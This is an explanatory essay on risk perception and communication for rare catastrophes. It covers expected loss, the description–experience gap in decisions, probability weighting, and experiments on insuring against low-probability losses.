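# Why unlikely catastrophes get poor public attention, and how such risks are communicated

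## Expected loss and what "poor attention" means

An unlikely catastrophe is an event that has a small chance of happening in any one year but would do very great harm, such as a large asteroid impact or a reactor meltdown near a big city. Psychologists, economists and risk analysts study how people respond when told of such a risk, and how scientists and officials can explain it clearly. A common complaint is that the public gives these events too little attention until one occurs. The complaint may well be right, but it depends on how much attention would be enough and what would count as evidence of it, and people who make the complaint often specify neither.

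### Two hazards with the same expected loss

The usual way to judge how much attention a risk deserves starts from expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose Hazard A kills 100 people every year, while Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. B's expected loss is 100,000 × 0.001, or 100 deaths a year, the same as A's.

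| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a typical year | 100 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst year | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss per year | 100 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Expected loss over 50 years | 5,000 deaths | 5,000 deaths |
| Chance of no deaths in 50 years | none | about 95% |

The probability that B doesn't happen in a given year is 0.999. If each year is independent of the others, the probability that it doesn't happen in 50 years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 0.951, which is the source of the 95%. Someone could believe for their whole adult life that the danger was imaginary, and 19 times out of 20 nothing would happen to correct them. Only after nearly 700 years is B more likely than not to have happened. A, meanwhile, leads to funerals and news reports every year.

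The two hazards can pose the same risk to any one person. In a country of 50 million, with the victims spread evenly, each resident has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from A in a given year and the same chance of dying from B, although B's deaths all come at once. The probability of an event is easily confused with the risk to one person. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) finds that an asteroid more than 140 metres wide is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given individual. But the asteroid figure is the chance of an impact anywhere on Earth, so the comparison alone doesn't show which of the two is more likely to kill that individual.

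Asteroids are the closest real equivalent to Hazard B. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, estimates their expected loss at about 91 deaths a year worldwide, between shark attacks (3 to 7) and earthquakes (36,000). Hardly any year has a toll near that average. The toll is zero in most years, sizeable in a few and enormous in an extremely small number over a billion years. The shark and asteroid figures appear in the same column of the same table, but they were derived differently. The shark figure extrapolates from reported deaths, while the asteroid figure comes from a model of how many objects exist, how often they hit and how many people each size would kill, with an assumed threshold above which ecosystems collapse.

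Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to reducing a risk to one number, because multiplying probability by consequence treats a rare disaster and a frequent mishap as equal when they are "clearly not the same thing at all". They wanted analysts to list what can go wrong, how likely each item is and how bad it would be, and to keep the whole list. Analysts can then use the list to draw a curve showing, for every level of damage, the yearly chance of at least that much. For A, that chance is 100% up to 100 deaths and zero beyond that, while for B it is 1 in 1,000 for any number of deaths up to 100,000. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk this way, as a probability distribution over outcomes. Expected loss is the average of that distribution, so it leaves out the small chance of 100,000 deaths that makes B a catastrophe.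 But it does allow hazards that work on very different time scales to be compared, at least to within a factor of ten or so.

### Counted chances and judged chances

The probabilities of hazards A and B were given, but those of real hazards have to be estimated. There are two rather different ways to do this.

Hydrologists can use gauge records to count the years in which a river rose above a given height. The count has errors, and a changing climate makes older years a worse guide, but anyone who doubts the figure can check the records. An event that has never happened has no such record, so someone who knows the subject has to weigh whatever related evidence exists and report how confident they are. UCLA's *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2001) observed that such indirect evidence is often the main evidence for low-probability, high-consequence events.

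Kaplan and Garrick call the first kind of number a frequency and keep the word "probability" for the second, which they define as a measure of a state of knowledge. They set its scale with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. If you give a horse a 0.632 probability of winning a race, you are claiming the same confidence that it will win. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a first-ever event therefore means the confidence you would have in drawing one particular coupon.

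The basket makes clear what the number means, but it gives a listener no reason to believe it. A listener can check a flood frequency against the record, but has to assess the expert when the number is a judgement, and most people have little information to help them do that.

Disagreement makes this harder. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. He would have called it perfectly safe to reach inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Neither would have made a mistake in reasoning. Experts who know different things will likewise give different probabilities for the same event, and from outside this can look like a field that doesn't know what it is talking about. (Sometimes it is that too.)

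Estimates of a risk can also change when the danger itself hasn't. In December 2004 astronomers calculated that Apophis, an asteroid almost 300 metres across, had a non-negligible chance of striking the Earth in 2029. Further observations ruled that out. Similarly, the estimate of 91 deaths a year was above 1,000 before a telescope search called the Spaceguard Survey. It fell mainly because astronomers found about 85% of the largest objects and established that none of them threatens an impact within the next century. The National Research Council points out that a survey improves people's knowledge of the risk but doesn't remove it. Someone who remembers only the earlier, higher figure might understandably think the scientists had exaggerated.

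People also can't rely on memory to judge an unlikely catastrophe. *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready*, a University of Leeds briefing note on household preparedness, says that people may find a novel risk harder to judge than one they have lived through.

Counted hazards can be hard to communicate too, because even a number that experts can defend does not automatically reach the people who live with the hazard. *How well are Londoners prepared for flooding?* (Russell and Khosa, 2026) compared what people in London believed about the flood risk to their own homes with modelled flood probabilities and found large differences. The study had only 183 online responses, so it is a pilot result and provides little evidence about London as a whole.

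### Four measures of attention

Attention can mean at least four things: how likely people think a risk is (judged probability), how much it troubles them (worry), where they rank it against other concerns (priority), and what they do about it (action). Surveys usually measure one or two of these. *Barriers of Influenza Vaccination Intention and Behavior*, a review of health research on why people decline flu vaccines, makes part of this separation by distinguishing risk as analysis from risk as feelings.

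For road accidents, the share of people who name a risk as their greatest can differ widely from the share who worry about it. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, interviewed nearly 147,000 people in 142 countries and territories during 2023. Vigers's *Road Accidents Remain World's Top Perceived Safety Risk* reports that 16% of adults named road accidents as the greatest risk to their safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The quiet hazards* (2026) puts the share at 14% in 2025, yet road accidents were also the risk that worried the most people. In the 2025 poll, the foundation found for the first time that at least half the world worried about each everyday risk on its list, including road accidents. A campaigner could quote the worry result to show that the public cares about road deaths, or the 14% to show that it neglects them.

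The gap comes partly from the questions, because a respondent can worry about everything on a list but can name only one greatest risk. When half the world worries about every item, a worry question is a poor measure of how people divide their attention.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What the world worries about* (2024) reports that 21% of people in high-income countries rank road accidents first among risks, compared with 9% in low-income countries, although people in rich countries are far less likely to die on the roads. One plausible reason is that people who face other dangers, such as hunger or violence, may rank traffic lower without thinking it any safer. Worry doesn't track harm very closely either. People who are satisfied with their local roads worry less about accidents on them, but satisfaction had no meaningful relationship with whether people had been harmed.

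The other two measures, judged probability and action, are easier to compare for a long power cut. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered 10,791 adults between February and May 2026. Of these, 35% thought it likely or very likely that a power cut of three days or more would hit their area within two years. Based on the bottled water people reported having at home, 4% had enough for three days at the recommended 3 litres per person per day, and 82% had less than one day's worth. Even if all of that 4% expected the power cut, only about one in nine of the people who expected it would have had enough water for three days.

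Action is hard to measure too. When the same survey asked people whether they had enough bottled water for three days, 37% said yes, even though the question specified at least 9 litres per person. The Cabinet Office advises readers to use the answers given in litres instead, which is surely right, but many surveys ask only the yes-or-no question.

People may also do little to prepare without being indifferent. Asked what might stop them from preparing further, 29% of respondents said they lacked the money, 23% didn't know enough about what to do, and 19% found emergencies too stressful or worrying to think about. That last group may well be paying a lot of attention. Most respondents (82%) gave the UK government full or large responsibility for preparing for emergencies, while 31% gave themselves that much. The government's role matters more for rarer dangers, because a household can store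 water but can't deflect an asteroid. For many catastrophes, the action to look for is therefore public spending or law.

People can also act without much concern. In a New York City survey of flood risk, Wharton's *Understanding Flood Risk Perceptions* (2014), 44% of respondents had bought flood insurance because it was mandatory and 21% had bought it voluntarily. Anyone who used the number of policies to measure concern would count both groups as taking floods seriously. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) found that floodplain residents in the city overestimated the probability of extreme floods, so the low number of voluntary buyers was not due to everyone thinking floods impossible.

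The four measures are still connected. In the Wharton survey, voluntary buyers worried more than the uninsured and expected more frequent and more damaging floods. *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination* (Liao, Wong and Fielding, 2013) followed 505 students and staff at a Hong Kong university from one flu season to the next. Feeling at risk in the first year predicted vaccination by the second somewhat better than judged probability did, though both were predictive. The study covered one university and one disease, so I would not rely on which measure predicted better.

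### The benchmark behind "poor"

Attention to a hazard is usually called "poor" when it is out of proportion to the hazard's expected loss. By that standard, Hazards A and B deserve equal attention, and a hazard with ten times the expected loss of either deserves ten times as much. The standard can't be applied exactly, because the share of people who worry about a hazard can't exceed 100%, but it can still rank hazards by how much attention they deserve.

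Rarity can't fully explain poor attention, because common hazards can get it too. Gallup's *About Half of World's Population Worried by Air Pollution* (2026) reports that 47% of adults don't worry about serious harm from the air they breathe, although air pollution contributed to an estimated total of about 8 million deaths in 2023. Road crashes kill far fewer people, around 1.2 million a year, but more people worry about them.

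By the same standard, the public can also pay too much attention to a risk. *Probability Times Consequence* (Probe International, 1986), a scientist's conference talk, describes how the public worried far more about the size of a possible nuclear meltdown than about its low estimated probability. The technical definition of risk gave the two equal weight, and the speaker had learned to regard the public's view of risk as an error for scientists to correct.

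The public's judgement was arguably reasonable. A society can absorb Hazard A indefinitely, but some losses would leave nobody to recover from them, and people averse to ruin will want to give those losses more than proportional weight. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk*, a chapter on planetary defence, calls average deaths per year "both flawed and confusing" as a measure, partly because it omits irreplaceable losses and the famine, migration or war that a large disaster can set off.

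Others would set the benchmark lower because the probability of an event that has never happened may be little better than a guess, and multiplying it by an enormous loss gives a large figure that is no more reliable. *Defending Planet Earth* leaves climate change out of its table of yearly deaths, partly because its committee did not think a reliable estimate existed. Attention in proportion to expected loss falls between these two positions, so it is a useful reference point even for people who reject it as a guide to action.

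Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, raises all of these difficulties. It has never arrived before, so every probability people quote for its date, or for a catastrophe that might follow, is based on judgement rather than a count of past cases.

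## Small probabilities that are described and small probabilities that are experienced

A probability that rests on judgement reaches the public as a description, usually a number or a phrase in a report or a news story. People learn about most everyday hazards from experience, by driving, crossing roads or leaving the back door unlocked and noticing what happens. Psychologists have found that these two ways of learning can lead to different choices even when the odds are identical. People who read about a small chance tend to choose as though it were larger than stated, while those who discover it by trial tend to choose as though it were smaller, and often as though it were zero.

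People tend to overweight rare events when the probabilities are described to them, and to underweight rare events when they learn the probabilities from experience. Researchers call this difference the description–experience gap. It explains how textbooks can report opposite findings that are both supported by good experiments. Unlikely catastrophes are hard to place in either category, because people read warnings about them while living through years in which they don't happen.

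### The weight of a stated probability

The claim that people overweight rare events comes mainly from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In prospect theory, people multiply the value they put on an outcome by a decision weight, which can be higher or lower than the outcome's probability. The 1992 version has a formula for this weight, which researchers such as Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, still fit to people's choices:

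w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ (gamma) is a number researchers estimate from the choices. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get more weight than they warrant and large ones get less. When γ is above 1, the reverse is true.

For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69. For a 1% chance of a loss, the numerator is 0.01 to the power of 0.69, or about 0.042, and the denominator is about 1.05, so the chance counts as about 4%. A 90% chance counts as only 77%. For small probabilities, the distortion grows proportionally larger as the probability shrinks. By the same formula, a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as about 8 in 1,000, and one in a million counts as about 72 in a million.

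Hazard B, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, would then get about eight times the weight its expected loss warrants. Hazard A's yearly deaths are certain, so their weight is exactly 1. People who knew these odds and chose as the formula predicts would pay far more to prevent B than A, whereas the usual complaint is that the public neglects unlikely catastrophes.

There is some direct evidence for probabilities this small. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes a question from Kahneman and Tversky's original study, in which people chose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is the same, but only 20% took the gamble. The choice was hypothetical, though, and most experiments on the description–experience gap use chances of 2.5% or more, so the one-in-a-million figure is an extrapolation.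 In insurance experiments, some people give very small chances no weight.

Researchers infer decision weights from choices, so a decision weight is also different from a belief. Someone could accurately repeat a stated probability of 1% but choose as though it were 4%. Of the four measures of attention, probability weighting is therefore the most closely related to action. It doesn't measure how likely people think an event is, or how much it worries them.

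### Learning the odds by trying

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa the same gambles in one of two forms. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons, without the odds. Each press of a button drew one outcome at random from the gamble behind it, and students could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one button for a draw that counted. The researchers paid only two cents a point.

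Four of the six problems offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. The last two columns give the share of students who took the gamble.

| Sure amount | Gamble | Rare outcome | Read the odds | Drew for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
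| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

The problem in the top row most resembles a catastrophe. Most students who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 points accepted a sure loss of 3 to avoid it, while most of those who drew for themselves took the gamble. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences were in the direction expected if the students who drew gave the rare outcome less weight, although one was too small to be statistically reliable.

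The students who drew typically stopped after 15 presses, about seven per button, and many never saw the rare outcome. How often they saw it strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often. These groups are tiny, but the second behaved much more like the students who had read the odds.

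People who judge a rare event from a small sample will almost inevitably misjudge its probability. If an event has a 1% chance on each draw, the probability of missing it 20 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, about 818 of them will never see the event, 165 will see it once and 17 will see it more than once. Going only by what they have seen, the 818 would put the chance at zero and the 165 would put it at 1 in 20. Nobody can observe a frequency of 1%, because the smallest frequency above zero that 20 draws can produce is 5%.

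The average of all 1,000 estimates would be right, but more than four in five people would estimate too low. Opinion about a real hazard could split in the same way. A large group who had never experienced it would think it negligible, and a small group who had experienced it would think it common.

Experience doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, after which about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure. A parent can look up that figure. A doctor knows it too, but has also seen many children vaccinated, almost certainly without a seizure. If the parent overweights the stated chance and the doctor underweights it, they could disagree about the vaccine even if they agree on the facts. In this case, the doctor's bias would probably do less harm.

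### The size of the gap

A 36-point difference is unusually large. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collected the raw data from 80 sets of results, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. People who had drawn outcomes for themselves made choices that seemed to underweight the rare outcome 9.7 percentage points more often than people who had read the odds. The gap was 13.4 points when the analysis instead counted choices that matched prospect theory's predictions.

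These averages combine two different kinds of problem. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount. When they chose between two gambles, it almost disappeared on the simpler measure and was much smaller on the other. In choices that included a sure amount, the gap was wider for rarer outcomes. Tying people's earnings to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap, which narrowed somewhat as people worked through more problems.

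Decisions about catastrophes mostly resemble the problems with the large gap. A household can pay a premium or accept a small chance of losing the house, and a government can pay for a flood barrier or accept a small chance of losing part of a city. So 20 points is probably a better guide than 10, although the experiments involved choices about modest sums of money. The rarity result also supports the larger figure, but "rare" in this research usually means any chance up to 20%, which would be very high for a catastrophe.

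### Why the choices differ

The simplest explanation is that people who draw for themselves often don't know the rare outcome exists. Wulff and colleagues found that the typical person drew 20 times in total, or 14 times when one option was a sure amount. In 36% of trials where people decided when to stop, they missed at least one possible outcome. This was the largest cause of the gap. But when the researchers looked only at trials where a person's draws closely matched the true odds, the gap still appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to check.

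Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tried to separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description - Experience gap*. Their 198 participants valued gambles based on decks of coloured cards. Some read the percentages. Others turned over all 40 cards in a deck, knowing that it was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen. A third group saw all the cards without a record and had to rely on memory. A fourth had the record but didn't know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, so they were unsure of the odds. The last group saw only 18 cards, so the mix they saw could not match the deck's.

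Seeing the rare colour too seldom was the only cause that produced a statistically significant gap by itself in people's plain choices. The researchers then estimated decision weights, with these typical (median) results for small chances of a prize:

| How people learned the odds | Weight on a 2.5% chance | Weight on a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Read the percentages | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Saw every card, with a record | 4.1% | 10.0% |
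| Saw every card, without a record | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| Saw 18 cards, with the rare colour under-represented | 1.2% | 3.6% |

People who had seen the whole deck and had a record of it still overweighted the small chance, though less than people who had read the percentages. This largely reconciles the two textbook claims. People who learn from experience often give a rare event less weight than its true probability warrants, because most of them have seen too little of it, but they may well give it more weight than what they have seen warrants.

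Memory may also matter. People without the record gave a 2.5% chance slightly less than 2.5% weight, and the difference from people who read the percentages was statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than the result about unrepresentative samples, and the gambles involved only gains.

Klingebiel and Zhu point out that even a perfectly representative sample leaves doubt that a stated probability removes. They imagine a manager whose existing product reliably makes $2 million. She has watched five firms launch a new product, which made $12 million for one of them and nothing for the other four. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 6. The observed success rate of 1 in 5 is higher than that, but five launches are a small sample. If she started with no view about the chance, there is still a 26% probability that the old product is better on average.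 If someone had told her the chance was exactly 20%, that probability would be zero. She might reasonably choose differently in the two cases, and an experimenter would record this as a difference in how she weights rare events.

To test this, they added a condition in which people read a record of someone else's draws, which gave them the same evidence as the person who drew, without the experience of drawing. In experiments with 513 people, about a third of the gap came from having a sample instead of a known probability. The rest came from drawing, though that part was not statistically reliable by itself.

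Klingebiel and Zhu's results also conflict with the card experiment on whether people underweight rare events that they have seen, and the question is still open. They estimated γ at 1.22 for people who drew for themselves, which means that those people underweighted rare events even relative to the draws they had seen. The 95% range ran from 0.97 to 1.64, so it just includes 1, which would mean no distortion.

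Fading memory of earlier draws is another possible explanation. Hertwig and colleagues found that the later half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the earlier half (75% of choices against 59%). A rare event is seldom among the latest few draws, so giving those more weight would make people neglect it. Later evidence is much more mixed. Of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues list, ten found that recent draws counted for more, nine found no such effect and two found the opposite. Erev describes experiments in which people's response to a rare, extreme outcome was weakest three rounds later and strongest 11 to 16 rounds later. If attention to disasters followed that pattern, it wouldn't simply peak after one and then decay, but it would be rash to convert rounds in an experiment into years.

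The best-supported cause is that the event is missing from a person's sample. This cause also applies most fully to an event that has never happened, because nobody's sample includes it.

### The same pattern without any risk

Researchers also disagree about why people overweight small probabilities that they read about. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that people do this mainly because the calculation is difficult, and much less because of their feelings about risk.

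Oprea's experiment used sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 and the other 90 were empty. As a lottery, this set paid the contents of one box opened at random, which is a 10% chance of $25. Oprea also offered each set as a "mirror", which paid the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, so the mirror of this set paid $2.50 for certain. Since there was no risk to like or dislike, anyone who valued this mirror at more or less than $2.50 was making a mistake.

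People overvalued the mirror anyway, much as they overvalued the lottery. Across all the problems, the pattern that economists usually attribute to probability weighting was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants behaved as a pure theory of risk preferences predicts, showing the pattern in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

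How to communicate a small chance depends on why people overweight it. If they treat 1% as 4% because they find the calculation hard, a clearer presentation might correct them. But if they do so because they particularly dislike small chances of large losses, talking them out of it would override a preference.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) soon challenged this result in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made errors on comprehension questions. They argue that these participants' noisy answers produced the apparent match between lotteries and mirrors. They also found that participants chose plainly inferior options 5 to 10 times as often as in earlier studies. A participant who thought that a mirror was just another lottery would value it like one, and that valuation wouldn't be evidence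 about complexity. The research blog Data Colada adds that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce the same predictions as prospect theory.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the pattern disappears only if you both exclude everyone who made even one error and look at the median participant. Among people who made no errors, he still finds the pattern in the average valuation, and he argues that the median summarises these data badly. Both sides agree that many participants made errors on the training questions, and that the typical participant who made none shows little of the pattern. This should lower confidence in the 97% figure, though a minority of careful people may still make the same mistake.

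The dispute is about why people who read about a small chance in these experiments mostly acted as though it were larger, not about whether they did. Oprea's result is also compatible with probability weighting, because people could distort probabilities and other fractions in the same way. The distortion would then appear both with and without risk.

### Warnings and uneventful years

In most of these experiments, people get either a description or a set of draws. Someone who has heard for 20 years that a disaster is possible has both a description of the risk and 20 years of experience without the disaster.

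Erev reports an experiment in which participants chose, in each of 25 rounds, between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They knew the odds from the start, but saw the results of each option only from the sixth round. Before any feedback, 49% chose the gamble. After five rounds with feedback, participants chose it 65% of the time, though the odds were the same and the description was still available.

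With a 1 in 20 chance of a loss in each round, the probability of no loss in five rounds is 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77%. Most participants had therefore been told that they risked losing 20 but had not seen it happen in their own few rounds. Erev describes people as behaving as if they believed that "it won't happen to me". The evidence for this is a change in choices, so a participant could still have recited the odds correctly while taking the gamble.

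Never having seen the loss can't be the full explanation, because by the last round about six in ten participants would have seen it at least once. Erev thinks people look back to the past occasions most similar to the present one, which are usually few. If the chance of a loss is 1 in 20, a set of 13 or fewer occasions is more likely than not to include no loss. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same is true of up to 692 occasions. On this account, someone could remember far back and understand the stated odds well, and still act on a few occasions when no loss occurred.

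Erev's summary covers the experiment only briefly. The initial split was almost even, so there was little overweighting for feedback to reverse. The shift of about 16 points is still considerable after only a few rounds in which nothing happened, especially since people had no reason to distrust the odds.

Quiet years should influence people's beliefs about a rare catastrophe far less. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Hazard B exists, and then 50 years pass without incident. That was certain to happen if B doesn't exist and about 95% likely if it does, so your confidence that B exists should fall only to about 49%. If people respond to those 50 years as they responded to feedback in the experiment, they will relax much more than the evidence justifies.

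This makes experience the better guide to how people will behave towards a hazard they have long lived with. But with a new warning, people are more likely to overweight the probability, because they hear the description before they have any quiet years to set against it. A hazard could alarm people when they first hear of it and leave them unmoved 20 years later, even if its probability stays the same. Repeating the odds may not prevent this, since the choices of Erev's participants shifted even though they faced the same odds in every round.

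The comparison with experiments has limits. A round is clearly defined in an experiment, but a floodplain resident might count years, wet winters or days. Cubitt and colleagues give another day without a burglary as an example of experience, and counting by days, 50 years would supply more than 18,000 uneventful draws. Real warnings, unlike the odds in a laboratory, can also lose people's trust, because the public may take quiet years as a sign that the forecaster was wrong. Finally, not everyone who lives with a rare hazard discounts it. In a survey by Botzen and colleagues, New York floodplain residents overestimated the probability of extreme floods.

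None of these experiments tests an event that has never happened to anyone, or one that would leave nobody to learn from it. But if the pattern carries over, the timing of a decision matters. A city that votes once for a flood barrier, soon after residents read the odds, makes something close to a decision from description. A household that must renew its flood insurance every year decides again after each dry winter, with one more uneventful year in its sample.

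## Treating a small chance as zero

Many households on floodplains seem never to think about floods. One explanation is that people ignore a risk when they judge its probability to be below some threshold, as though the chance were zero. They consider how bad the loss would be and what protection would cost only when they judge the probability to be above that threshold.

Ignoring every probability below a threshold is different from giving small probabilities too little weight. Someone who gives a 1 in 1,000 chance half the weight it warrants will still care more as the possible loss grows, and will act if the loss is large enough. Someone with a threshold of 1 in 100 will disregard Hazard B's 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people just as they would a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing ten.

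### Homeowners without disaster insurance

Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, describe a survey in which interviewers visited 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. About half of them had insurance. A significant number didn't know they could buy it or were wrong about its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it could do. Even people with firm views about the likely loss and the premium often made choices that standard economic theory didn't predict. In that theory, people who dislike risk should be keenest to insure against rare, ruinous losses, because money matters more to someone who has just lost most of theirs.

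A large number of the uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid, though economists might suspect that people go without insurance because they expect the government to pay for the damage. Price doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since people often fail to buy even heavily subsidised cover. Kunreuther and Slovic concluded that people mostly weren't interested. Those they questioned were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards, which is understandable if everyone has a "finite reservoir of concern" and would get nothing done if they worried about every remote danger. People also tended to see insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out looked like a waste of money.

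Yet people readily pay to avoid small losses. Schwarcz (2010), in *Insurance Demand Anomalies and Regulation*, cites a study in which 57% of households offered insurance for telephone-line repairs bought it, paying 45 cents a month for cover with an expected value of 26 cents. Customers of a German insurer were also keener to insure bicycles against theft than to insure against floods, even after researchers accounted for differences in expected loss.

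These comparisons are consistent with a threshold but don't prove there is one. A telephone repair plan and a flood policy differ in many ways besides the probability of a claim, including how much customers know about the risk and how hard the cover is to buy. Researchers therefore ran laboratory experiments that varied the probability and kept everything else the same.

### Opposite results from similar experiments

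Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns. They would lose points if the ball was blue, unless they had bought insurance for that urn, at a price of 1 point. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue and the loss was 1,000 points. In another, 1 in 4 was blue and the loss was 4 points. The expected loss was 1 point for every urn, so a person who disliked risk should have been most eager to insure against the 1,000-point loss.

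*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that participants bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it offers is that people treat a chance below some threshold as zero. The other is that each additional point lost hurts less than the one before, so losing 1,000 points feels less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one. Kunreuther and Slovic report that people showed the same preference in a five-hour farming game in which their results determined their pay.

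Later experiments often failed to reproduce this. In *To Insure or not to Insure?*, Theil (2000) gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as the average number of losses per thousand. The premium again equalled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 urns (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students who chose insurance |
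|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5 in 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

The students were about twice as likely to insure against the rarest loss as against the most common one. Theil also reports that students in Quebec and Geneva had shown no clear preference when they saw all the questions together, but had preferred to insure against rare, large losses when they saw them one at a time in mixed order. After comparing four groups, Theil concluded that the 1977 result was an artefact of using urns and points.

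That conclusion is too strong. Only the original participants saw points, and only the Vienna students saw losses per thousand, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the many other differences between the groups. But the 1977 pattern is clearly not a general rule about how people respond to rare losses.

Three economists then tested it with real money. Nearly all participants earned $60 by answering quiz questions. They then decided whether to insure against each of 18 gambles, shown one at a time and in different orders. One gamble was chosen at random at the end to count, and any uninsured loss came out of the participant's earnings. When the economists varied the probability of a loss, they kept the expected loss and the ratio of the premium to the expected loss constant. Comparisons of real insurance markets rarely hold both constant. The 1977 urn study did, but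 its participants had nothing at stake.

Participants in the experiment bought more insurance against the less likely losses. If people buy too little insurance against real catastrophes, the low probability can't be the only reason. Other possible causes include ignorance of the policy, distrust of the insurer and the effort of buying it. But participants could lose no more than the $60 they had just earned, and they might behave differently if they could lose a house.

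The participants had also read the odds, and people who read a small probability tend to overweight it. In *Self-protection against repeated low probability risks* (Shafran, 2011), people instead chose repeatedly whether to pay for protection and saw what happened each time. When the expected losses were equal, they protected themselves more often against the more likely loss. Together, the two results fit the description–experience gap, but that gap can't explain the 1977 urn results, because those participants had also read the odds.

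### Two peaks at one per cent

About 40% of Theil's students declined insurance against the 1 in 1,000 loss. A yes-or-no choice can't show whether they thought the insurance was worth slightly less than its price or worth nothing. In *Insurance for low-probability hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) measured how much people valued insurance by having them bid for it with real money over several rounds. In their first experiment, the insurance protected against a $4 loss whose probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents, the bids formed two separate groups, one at zero and the other far above 4 cents.

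When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, the bids split in a similar way. This is what we would expect if people ignore chances below a fixed threshold, because a larger loss doesn't make the event more likely. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that people bid zero the first time only because an expected loss of four cents wasn't worth thinking about.

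The split lasted through 50 rounds of the $40 experiment. With a 1% chance of loss in each round, a person has about a 61% chance of seeing no loss in 50 rounds and about a 91% chance of seeing at most one. A person who bid zero would therefore usually have seen little to suggest that this was a mistake, and a person who bid several times the expected loss could still feel prudent.

An average would hide the difference between people who ignore a small risk and people who overweight it. Suppose ten people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, which is an expected loss of 40 cents. Six bid nothing and four bid $2.50. The mean bid is $1, so a researcher could conclude that people overweight small probabilities. The median is zero, so another researcher could conclude from the same bids that people ignore them. Neither figure describes the whole group, and nobody bid close to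 the expected loss.

A single probability-weighting curve has the same problem, because the usual curves can explain the high bids but not the bids of zero. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that these curves imply that people would insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price.

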